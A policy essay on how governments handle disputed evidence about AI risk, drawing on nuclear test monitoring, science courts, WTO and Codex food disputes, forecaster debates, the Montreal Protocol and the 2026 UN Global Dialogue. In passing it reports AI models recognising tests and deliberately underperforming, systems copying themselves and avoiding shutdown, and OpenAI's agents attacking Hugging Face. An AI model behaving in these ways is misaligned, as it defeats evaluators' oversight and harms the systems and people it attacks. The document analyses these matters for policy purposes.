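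Some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it, which an explosion can't do. The rock under Semipalatinsk also stayed the same, so seismologists could apply what they learned in 1988 to tests from years earlier. AI models can change much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union took more than three months to get from a signed agreement to the second jointly measured explosion, and an AI company might replace a model in that time. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Joint work on methods therefore stays useful for longer than joint results, provided that the methods still work on the next model.

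Secrecy is a problem in monitoring nuclear tests and in testing AI models. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away reveal little about a bomb's design, while on-site methods such as CORRTEX are more intrusive, according to *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods*. Testers with deep access to a closed AI model might learn how it works or steal its weights, and the company that owns it can refuse them access. A government testing a model may also not want to show a rival its questions on hacking or biological weapons. The Singapore Consensus calls for research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information.

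AI has one advantage over nuclear testing in that two governments can examine identical copies of the same model. The United States and China could each download GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has released, run the same public tests and exchange complete records. Neither would have to reveal anything secret, and any difference in the results would come from chance or from how each side ran the tests. They could then find the cause, much as seismologists traced the excess Soviet yields to the rock.

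This would not cover the most capable systems, which are closed. Casper and Mindermann estimate that models with downloadable weights trail them by 3 to 12 months.

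## Votes, tribunals and adversarial hearings

Joint measurement works only if rivals cooperate. Adversarial procedures need less cooperation because each side presents its own case and attacks the other's, and then judges or voters decide between them. A single government can't block the result, whereas Saudi Arabia did so when IPCC delegates discussed the figures on income groups. Opponents also have good reason to look for weak assumptions in each other's evidence, which colleagues on a panel may be too polite or too busy to do.

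### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an institution to judge scientific disputes that affect public policy. He thought people on both sides of such disputes tended to misrepresent facts for political ends. Jurs (2010) explains in *Science Court* that concern about partisan influence on science led to vigorous public debate about the idea in the mid-1970s. In 1976 a presidential task force headed by Kantrowitz recommended creating the court.

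It would have worked like this:

1. The organisers separate the factual questions in a dispute from the value questions and take up only the factual ones. Whether a food dye causes tumours in rats is factual, while whether to ban it is partly a question of values.
2. Scientists from each side act as advocates and present their claims and evidence.
3. The advocates cross-examine each other in front of the judges, who are scientists from neighbouring fields with no involvement in the dispute.
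4. The judges publish their findings, which stand until new evidence appears. They don't recommend a policy.

Choosing judges from neighbouring scientific fields is clever because they can follow a technical argument without having a reputation at stake in it. Many members of the UN AI Panel, by contrast, assess the fields in which they made their careers.

*The Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) defended Kantrowitz's design against some of its critics, but the general reaction was lukewarm and no government adopted it. Minnesota came closest in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. The governor offered them a science court on the line's health effects. The farmers also wanted to debate whether the line was needed, the two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never met.

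Facts and values are also harder to separate than Kantrowitz assumed. Judges who rule on whether a chemical causes cancer must decide how much evidence is enough. If they demand stronger proof, they will clear more harmful chemicals but condemn fewer harmless ones. Deciding which mistake is worse is a value judgment, and the judges would have made it within a finding that looked purely scientific. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk, a political theorist, argues for reviving the court without the strict division between facts and values.

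Allan Mazur, a member of Kantrowitz's task force, described a related difficulty in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981). He imagines an opponent of apple juice who argues before a science court that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. A few good studies could establish a particular harm, but no number of studies that find no harm could rule out every possible one.

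An AI company that says its new model is safe is in the same position as the defenders of apple juice. The verdict would depend heavily on which side had the burden of proof, and somebody would have to assign that burden before hearing any evidence.

### The dispute over hormone-treated beef

Trade tribunals hold hearings on disputed science. In 1989 the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones widely, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996.

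The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets each government choose how much protection it wants, but sets conditions:

- A government must base its measure on a risk assessment and have sufficient scientific evidence for it.
- If the measure conforms to an international standard, tribunals presume that it is legal. For food, these standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body run by two UN agencies.
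- A government can be stricter than the standard if it has a scientific justification.
- Where the evidence is insufficient, a government can act provisionally while it looks for more.

A WTO panel ruled against the ban in 1997. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, agreed that the ban was illegal but gave governments more freedom than the panel had. Its report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), held that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion that matches mainstream scientific opinion. Governments usually follow the mainstream, but they may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The assessment did not have to quantify the risk, and it could consider how the hormones are used on real farms, including possible misuse.

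The Europeans still lost, because their studies suggested that the hormones could cause cancer in general but did not examine residues in meat. Their best support on residues came from George Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, who estimated that about 110,000 of every million American women would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from hormones given to cattle. The Appellate Body noted that this figure did not come from Lucier's own research on residues, and held that it could not outweigh studies that had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. A government could rely on a minority of scientists, but only if they had studied the risk in question.

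The ban stayed in place. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, and Canada to impose them on a smaller amount. The EU commissioned new studies and in 2003 replaced the ban with a permanent one on oestradiol, the hormone that worried it most, and provisional bans on five others. It said it now complied, and brought its own case when the United States and Canada kept their tariffs.

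In its October 2008 report on that case, the Appellate Body said that a tribunal should check only whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support a government's risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. The evidence can come from a minority view if the work behind it meets the scientific community's standards of rigour.

The Appellate Body also found the panel's hearing unfair. Two of the panel's scientific advisers had taken part in the international hormone assessments that the EU was disputing. The problem was that the panel had in effect asked them to judge criticism of their own work, rather than any tie to industry. This kind of conflict would be hard to avoid in AI safety, where a small number of researchers write many of the main studies and also review them.

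The Appellate Body threw out the panel's findings but could not complete the analysis itself, so it never decided whether the new ban was legal. It told the parties to begin another case, but they negotiated instead. In 2009 the EU kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota, initially 20,000 tonnes a year, for beef from cattle raised without growth hormones. The United States gradually lifted its tariffs. In 2019 the EU reserved most of an enlarged quota for American producers.

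The litigation did some good by exposing a gap in the European evidence and giving the EU a reason to pay for research on it. But 13 years passed between the first complaint and the deal, and neither side had to change its mind about the hormones.

### Narrow votes on food standards

Codex members usually adopt standards by consensus. But in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement gave these standards legal weight, they adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), the WTO's first hormones panel held that it did not need to consider whether members had adopted the standards by consensus or by a vote.

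The next big dispute was over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner. An expert committee convened by the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency had proposed limits for its residues in meat. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, objected in 2009 that the committee relied on a study of only six people. In 2011, Codex members voted 68 to 59 against holding a secret vote on the limits. USTR, the US trade office, complained that "political considerations should not cloud" the decisions of a food safety authority.

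The limits on the veterinary drug ractopamine passed in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied. The standard allows 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram of muscle, with higher limits for liver and kidney (UN News, 2012).

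Supporters presented the result as a victory for science. An American feed industry leader quoted in All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012) said that "food safety and science has prevailed" and that this was only the third vote in Codex's 49 years. The US delegation took a similar view in the USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU farm ministers deplored the adoption of a standard by such a small majority and stressed that their own ban remained.

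The vote strengthened the exporters' legal position. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out that a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge bans in places such as China and the EU. But the vote gave opponents no new reason to think the drug was safe, because it counted the positions of governments, many of which had an interest in selling meat or protecting farmers. Despite the Codex limit, the large American pork producers Tyson and JBS gave up ractopamine in 2019 so that they could sell to China, which still banned it.

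### Debates between AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried adversarial debate on AI risk without judges or votes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

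The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online. They also met opponents in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators stepped in when the discussion turned combative.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
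| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The forecasts are group medians and don't represent experts in general. The institute chose participants because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

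Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to OpenAI's newly released GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four questions about the future: how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived, and gave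 more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as informative. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery. If the discovery would lower their estimate to 6.2% and its absence would raise it to 29.7%, the weighted average is still 25%, but either result would change their estimate.

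The crux that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups also disagreed about what some evidence would mean. Ten participants thought an AI-era boom with world economic growth above 15% in a single year would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk and four saw no effect.

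Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a similar result from a larger tournament in 2022, in which four months of discussion did not move either side much. The pattern also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked on studies with their opponents and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% called the matter complicated.

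By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same pattern over the following period. These results should lower confidence in sceptical forecasts of AI capabilities. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because people who forecast the 38 questions accurately were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did not.

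### More recent attempts

*AI 2027* expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects slower change, like that brought by electricity. In July 2025 the two forecasting teams met at a workshop and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, but found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists what they agreed on, including independent audits of frontier models, stronger protection for whistleblowers and no AI control over critical systems.

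However, agreement between opponents does not prove them right. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But in October 2026, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted a central hypothesis in computer science.

Other work has examined why the arguments persist. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on a popular podcast and concluded that they differed mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI began to speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data on this may not settle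 the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who don't debate each other. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and experts gave 62%. Superforecasters are usually the more sceptical group, but they gave the higher estimate for this more ordinary kind of disaster.

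The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey closed in June, about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the attack was the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics in 2023 said would change their minds.

AI models may make such exercises cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026) used an AI tool as an impartial observer in a dispute between social scientists. At least some participants in a dispute about the dangers of AI would reasonably object to an AI observer.

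### Which AI disputes suit a hearing

A hearing is most useful for a specific question about a documented past event. OpenAI and METR disagree about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the logs are directly relevant. OpenAI left the agents' instructions out of its report, but in a hearing METR's investigators could question the OpenAI researchers who wrote them. The judges could be software security experts with no stake in either organisation. They would need the power to demand documents, or OpenAI could again choose what to disclose.

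A tribunal is also suitable for disputes about how to interpret published studies. Someone assigned to argue against the UN AI Panel's conclusion about American and Danish jobs would probably have noticed that only one of the two studies singled out young workers. The Panel could get much of this benefit without a tribunal by appointing two members to argue against each main finding before publication.

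The probability that people will lose control of AI is a poor subject for a hearing, even though it is a factual question in Kantrowitz's sense. The forecasters understood each other's arguments and still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. Judges would have no better evidence, so their verdict would mostly reflect whose starting assumptions they shared. Governments would learn more from both estimates and the reasons for them.

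A narrow claim, such as that a particular safeguard stops a particular method of attack, is much easier to test than a claim that a model is safe in general, because the other side can try the attack in front of the judges.

Votes are a reasonable way to choose a policy, including how much risk to accept, but not to establish a fact. Governments may not need to agree on the facts before choosing a policy. One sceptic in the 2023 debate thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, and the two rival groups of forecasters agreed on audits while disagreeing wildly about the long term.

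Any AI tribunal would also have to be much faster than the WTO. A ruling on how dangerous a model is would be of little use 13 years later, though a ruling on whether its developer had broken a safety commitment might still be useful. The parties to the hormones case could all afford lawyers and scientists, but a country with few AI researchers would struggle to cross-examine OpenAI's. It would probably do better with a shared assessment that it had helped to commission.

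## How much evidence is enough to act

A government may trust an expert assessment and still not know whether the evidence justifies new rules. The decision is especially hard with AI, which changes faster than researchers can study its effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

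The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term in its executive summary, but stresses the danger of delay. The Panel warns that governments might get the evidence they need too late to use it. The summary doesn't mention that early rules can also go wrong, so a minister who reads only the summary would miss that risk.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply later. AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, which leaves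 governments less time to make corrections. The Panel notes that electricity took decades to reach most households, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

### A simple rule

Let p be the probability of some harm, L the loss if it happens, e the share of the loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting. Acting pays when

p × L × e > C.

Suppose a government fears an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals that would do $50 billion of damage. Safety rules would cost $1 billion and prevent 40% of the damage, or $20 billion. The rules are worth their cost if the probability of an attack is above 5%, so the government can justify them without proof that an attack is coming, and even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. At a probability of 10%, the rules would save $2 billion on average, for a net gain of $1 billion.

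The government could instead wait until research shows for certain whether the attack will happen. It would then save the cost of the rules in the 90% of cases where they turn out to be unnecessary, but rules introduced later might prevent less of the loss. If they would prevent a share f, waiting is worth

p × (L × f − C) = 0.1 × (50f − 1),

which is more than $1 billion only if f is above 22%. Waiting is therefore the better choice if delay reduces the share of the loss prevented from 40% to 30%, but not if it reduces it to 20%.

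| Probability of harm | Value of acting now ($ billion) | Waiting is better if later rules would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.8 | Any share |
| 5% | 0 | More than 2% |
| 10% | 1.0 | More than 22% |
| 20% | 3.0 | More than 32% |
| 50% | 9.0 | More than 38% |

This comparison makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that research is free and will give a definite answer in time. For some questions, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI agents, research may never give one. A government that waits for that answer could end up just as uncertain as before, with fewer ways to prevent the harm.

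The rule also shows why Collingridge valued decisions that governments can reverse. Suppose that, if the danger proved unreal, the government could repeal the rules after spending half their cost. Acting now at a probability of 10% would then be worth $1.45 billion instead of $1 billion, and acting would be worthwhile at any probability above about 2.6%.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who bears them. An AI company may pay for most of the precautions, while patients would suffer most of the harm from an attack on hospitals. Costs also differ between countries. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Malawi's technology minister said that small countries must meet the same standards as large ones without their scale. He described an "impossible choice" between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind, according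 to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

People also disagree about the size of the loss, especially when it includes deaths or harm to future generations, and the size can matter more than the probability. After the 2023 debate between forecasters, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. If the loss in the example is 50, only the concerned group's estimate is above the 5% threshold. If the loss is 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.05% and both groups should favour acting.

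But the same arithmetic could justify spending money on almost any imaginary disaster, if someone describes it as big enough. Governments can guard against this by asking for evidence that an action would work. For AI, they often don't know whether it would. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but that real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Better evidence about what works would help governments at least as much as a better estimate of the danger.

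Nobody can calculate the probability of a harm that has never happened. Governments have often responded to such uncertainty with the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle fits the rule above fairly well, because governments can act without certainty but must still weigh the cost.

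The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, sets out a stronger version of the precautionary principle, in which the promoters of an activity must prove that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version forbids every option, including regulation, because regulation can also do harm. For example, radiologists already use AI to detect breast cancer earlier, so a rule that kept such a tool out of hospitals until its makers had proved it completely safe would probably lead to more deaths.

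In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of governments regulating something harmless for the European Environment Agency, and judged only four to be false alarms. The true number may be higher, because some of the other cases were still unresolved and the agency had long argued for precaution. Even so, critics of regulation had supplied many of these examples, and most of them did not hold up.

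### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof for AI rules can make governments neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the harms. Companies choose what to disclose, some effects are hard to measure, and a kind of harm that has never occurred leaves no data. The researchers also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

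They think the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. These measures usually cost much less than restrictions on what companies may build, so they pass the test above even when harm is less likely.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take a more favourable view of evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They want scientific understanding to guide AI rules, but they too think policy should speed up the production of evidence. They recommend that governments encourage tests before release, monitor harm after release, protect outside researchers who examine models, and require companies to publish more about their safety practices.

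Casper and colleagues differ from Bommasani and colleagues mostly on what governments should do while the evidence is thin. Casper's group worries that governments will treat missing evidence as a reason to do nothing, while Bommasani's group worries more that hype will drive policy. They largely agree on practical next steps, and both Casper and Bommasani belong to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

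California's experience shows that waiting for evidence can still lead to legislation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and he asked for rules based on empirical evidence. He then commissioned a report from experts, three of whom also wrote the *Science* article with Bommasani. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a disclosure law. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the law's reporting provisions draw on both the state's expert report and the *International AI Safety Report*.

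The evidence led to a law within a reasonable time. But SB 53 mainly makes companies describe their precautions, while SB 1047 would have given the state more power to decide whether those precautions were adequate. The year's delay produced a law that is less burdensome but may also prevent less harm.

Other critics of early regulation fear that it will lock in mistakes. The EU's AI Act offers some support for this fear. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. That threshold made sense when developers improved models mainly by making them larger. Since then, Bengio and colleagues report, more of the improvement has come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including some that let a model use more computing power for each answer. A model below the threshold might therefore be more dangerous than one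 above it.

The EU anticipated this problem and let the European Commission change the threshold without a new law. Other parts of the Act were harder to change. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU needed another law in 2026 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. Companies that had prepared for the original date spent some money earlier than they needed to. Still, the EU did correct its timetable, which suggests that early rules are less permanent than critics fear.

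Delaying regulation can also lock in mistakes, because firms and schools build their work around AI products that nobody has tested properly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, presents a mathematical model in which society learns about a technology's dangers as it spreads, and some of the damage is hard to undo. Under those conditions, society does best to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. If these assumptions hold for AI, the value of waiting to learn more is a reason to slow the spread of risky systems, as well as a common argument for putting off regulation.

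### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

A government can avoid arguing during a crisis about how much evidence is enough by settling the question beforehand. Incident-reporting laws, such as those in California and the EU, are the simplest example because they specify which events a company must disclose. But a report alone doesn't oblige anyone to respond.

Some AI companies have gone further with "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular safeguards if its model acquires a named dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, 12 had published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage such risks.

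These commitments have had some effect. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI stated that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Thresholds also depend on tests to detect the relevant capability, and those tests are unreliable if a model can recognise them and deliberately underperform.

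The EU's AI Act requires different amounts of evidence for different steps. To send an alert, the scientific panel needs only a "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must explain its reasons but doesn't have to prove them. To demand measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

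This arrangement is sensible because an unnecessary investigation does much less damage than an unnecessary ban. Under the rule, a small C justifies a step at a low probability of harm. Officials can ignore the usual advisory report, but the Commission has to decide after every alert whether to investigate, even though it doesn't have to investigate each time.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

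Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. British scientists had reported the hole two years earlier, and an aircraft expedition was collecting the strongest evidence of its cause the same month the treaty was signed. The treaty began with fairly modest limits, under which governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

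The negotiators required governments to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments from panels of experts. In 1989 the experts reported that halving CFC use would not be enough. The next year governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. At later meetings, governments added more chemicals and set earlier deadlines.

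The treaty makes it unusually easy to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Governments only have to agree on an "adjustment", which binds every member about six months later, whereas adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. If governments try and fail to reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, so one government can't block a tighter limit as it can block a sentence in an IPCC summary.

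Starting with modest limits also produced evidence about costs. Once companies knew that limits were coming, they worked harder on substitutes, many of which were cheaper than industry had predicted. Governments in 1990 knew more than in 1987 about the danger and the price of avoiding it. If they had waited for that knowledge before setting any limit, companies would have had less reason to produce it.

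AI lacks several conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Governments can count tonnes of CFCs, but they have no agreed unit for dangerous capability. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes, while an AI company can't easily sell a replacement for a model that is too dangerous to release. Reviewing the evidence every four years would also be far too slow for AI.

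The procedure could still work for something governments can count. They could agree, for example, that companies must report serious incidents within 15 days, then shorten the deadline or widen the definition of a serious incident after each annual assessment by the UN AI Panel. At present, governments discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue, but its reports don't lead to any such decision.

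### When more research prolongs a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, gives a reason to expect little from further assessments. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that people in political disputes often debate the science when they actually disagree about values. Nature is complicated enough that careful researchers can find sound evidence for each side, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". Scientists from different disciplines also study different parts of a problem, and each part often fits a particular set of values. More research may therefore give every side more evidence for its position.

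Sarewitz gives the disputed Florida vote in the 2000 US presidential election as one example. If officials had asked scientists to establish who really won, statisticians and experts on voting machines could have studied the ballots for years and still disagreed about which marks should count as votes. The courts ended the dispute without settling that question. Sarewitz concludes that politicians should first bring disagreements about values into the open and deal with them, and that science becomes more useful once people have agreed on what they want to achieve.

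AI raises many such disputes. For example, the American and Danish studies of AI and jobs could both be correct and still support opposite policies.

But Sarewitz's advice depends on people knowing their values before they know the facts. Someone may object to strict rules on AI agents only because the danger seems remote, and evidence that agents had broken into another company's systems could change their mind. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes replied more generally in the same issue of *Environmental Science & Policy*. She agreed that science almost never provides absolute proof, but argued that it can produce a robust consensus and inform people about the likely consequences of their choices.

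The ozone treaty partly supports both of them. New findings clearly helped persuade governments to tighten the limits. But hardly anyone valued CFCs for their own sake, and once substitutes existed, few people had to give up much. A dispute about slowing AI development would involve larger sacrifices and deeper disagreement about what progress is for.

Before funding more research, it is useful to ask each side what finding would change its position. The research is worth paying for if both sides can name one, but if neither can, politicians should negotiate instead of commissioning more studies.

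### What governments did with the UN Panel's findings

Governments first discussed the UN AI Panel's findings together at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The EU said in its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), that this was the first time all UN members had held a dedicated meeting on the subject.

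The UN's leaders had already taken a position on the evidence dilemma. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records Secretary-General António Guterres telling governments "Do not wait" when the Panel launched its report on 1 July. In Geneva, the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa asked ministers not to wait for certainty "that will not arrive in time to matter". Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said that the report recommends no policies, then added that in his opinion the present path was "seriously dangerous". Both co-chairs' remarks are from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

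Ressa is right that certainty will come too late for many decisions. But whether a government should wait also depends on what measure it would take instead, how well that measure would work and what it would cost. The Panel leaves the choice of measures to governments, so its findings alone can't show that acting now is better than waiting.

Guterres named four priorities, which IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he called for common methods of testing advanced systems and proposed a pledge to protect children. The pledge would require companies to test any system a child can use, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help. He also insisted that people, not machines, must make high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing.

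Governments drew different conclusions from the same report. Austria called for a binding global framework because "voluntary guidelines are not enough". Eswatini's prime minister also wanted enforceable rules. Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance", meaning poorer countries need skills, computing power and money before they can follow demanding rules. The United Kingdom saw the Panel as a source of common evidence and did not ask for new obligations.

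Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The US government had opposed the project from the start. It declared its opposition to all multilateral AI governance the day before the Dialogue formally launched in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI".

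The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest that much of this disagreement was about priorities, as Sarewitz would expect. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. The government of a country that cannot afford reliable electricity may accept everything the Panel writes about dangerous agents and still prefer to spend its money on improving the power supply.

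At the close of the Dialogue, its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said that delegates had heard the Panel's plea to act before they were certain, according to the United Nations transcript. But the meeting adopted no binding commitments. It led to a summary by the two co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills.

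The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, if governments weigh it against the risks and build capacity
- the need to narrow gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills
- human rights, particularly the protection of children
- international cooperation, for which the UN offers a meeting place

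The four points contain little that a government would have disputed before the Panel wrote its report. They don't mention control of AI agents or independent testing of advanced models, two of the Panel's most urgent subjects. They also contain no prohibitions. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include some, such as outright bans on social scoring and on AI that makes chemical or biological threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

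Most of the concrete steps concerned capacity. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network that will share AI expertise, and Guterres promised proposals for a global fund. On safety, Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, though its minister did not say the Panel's findings had prompted it.

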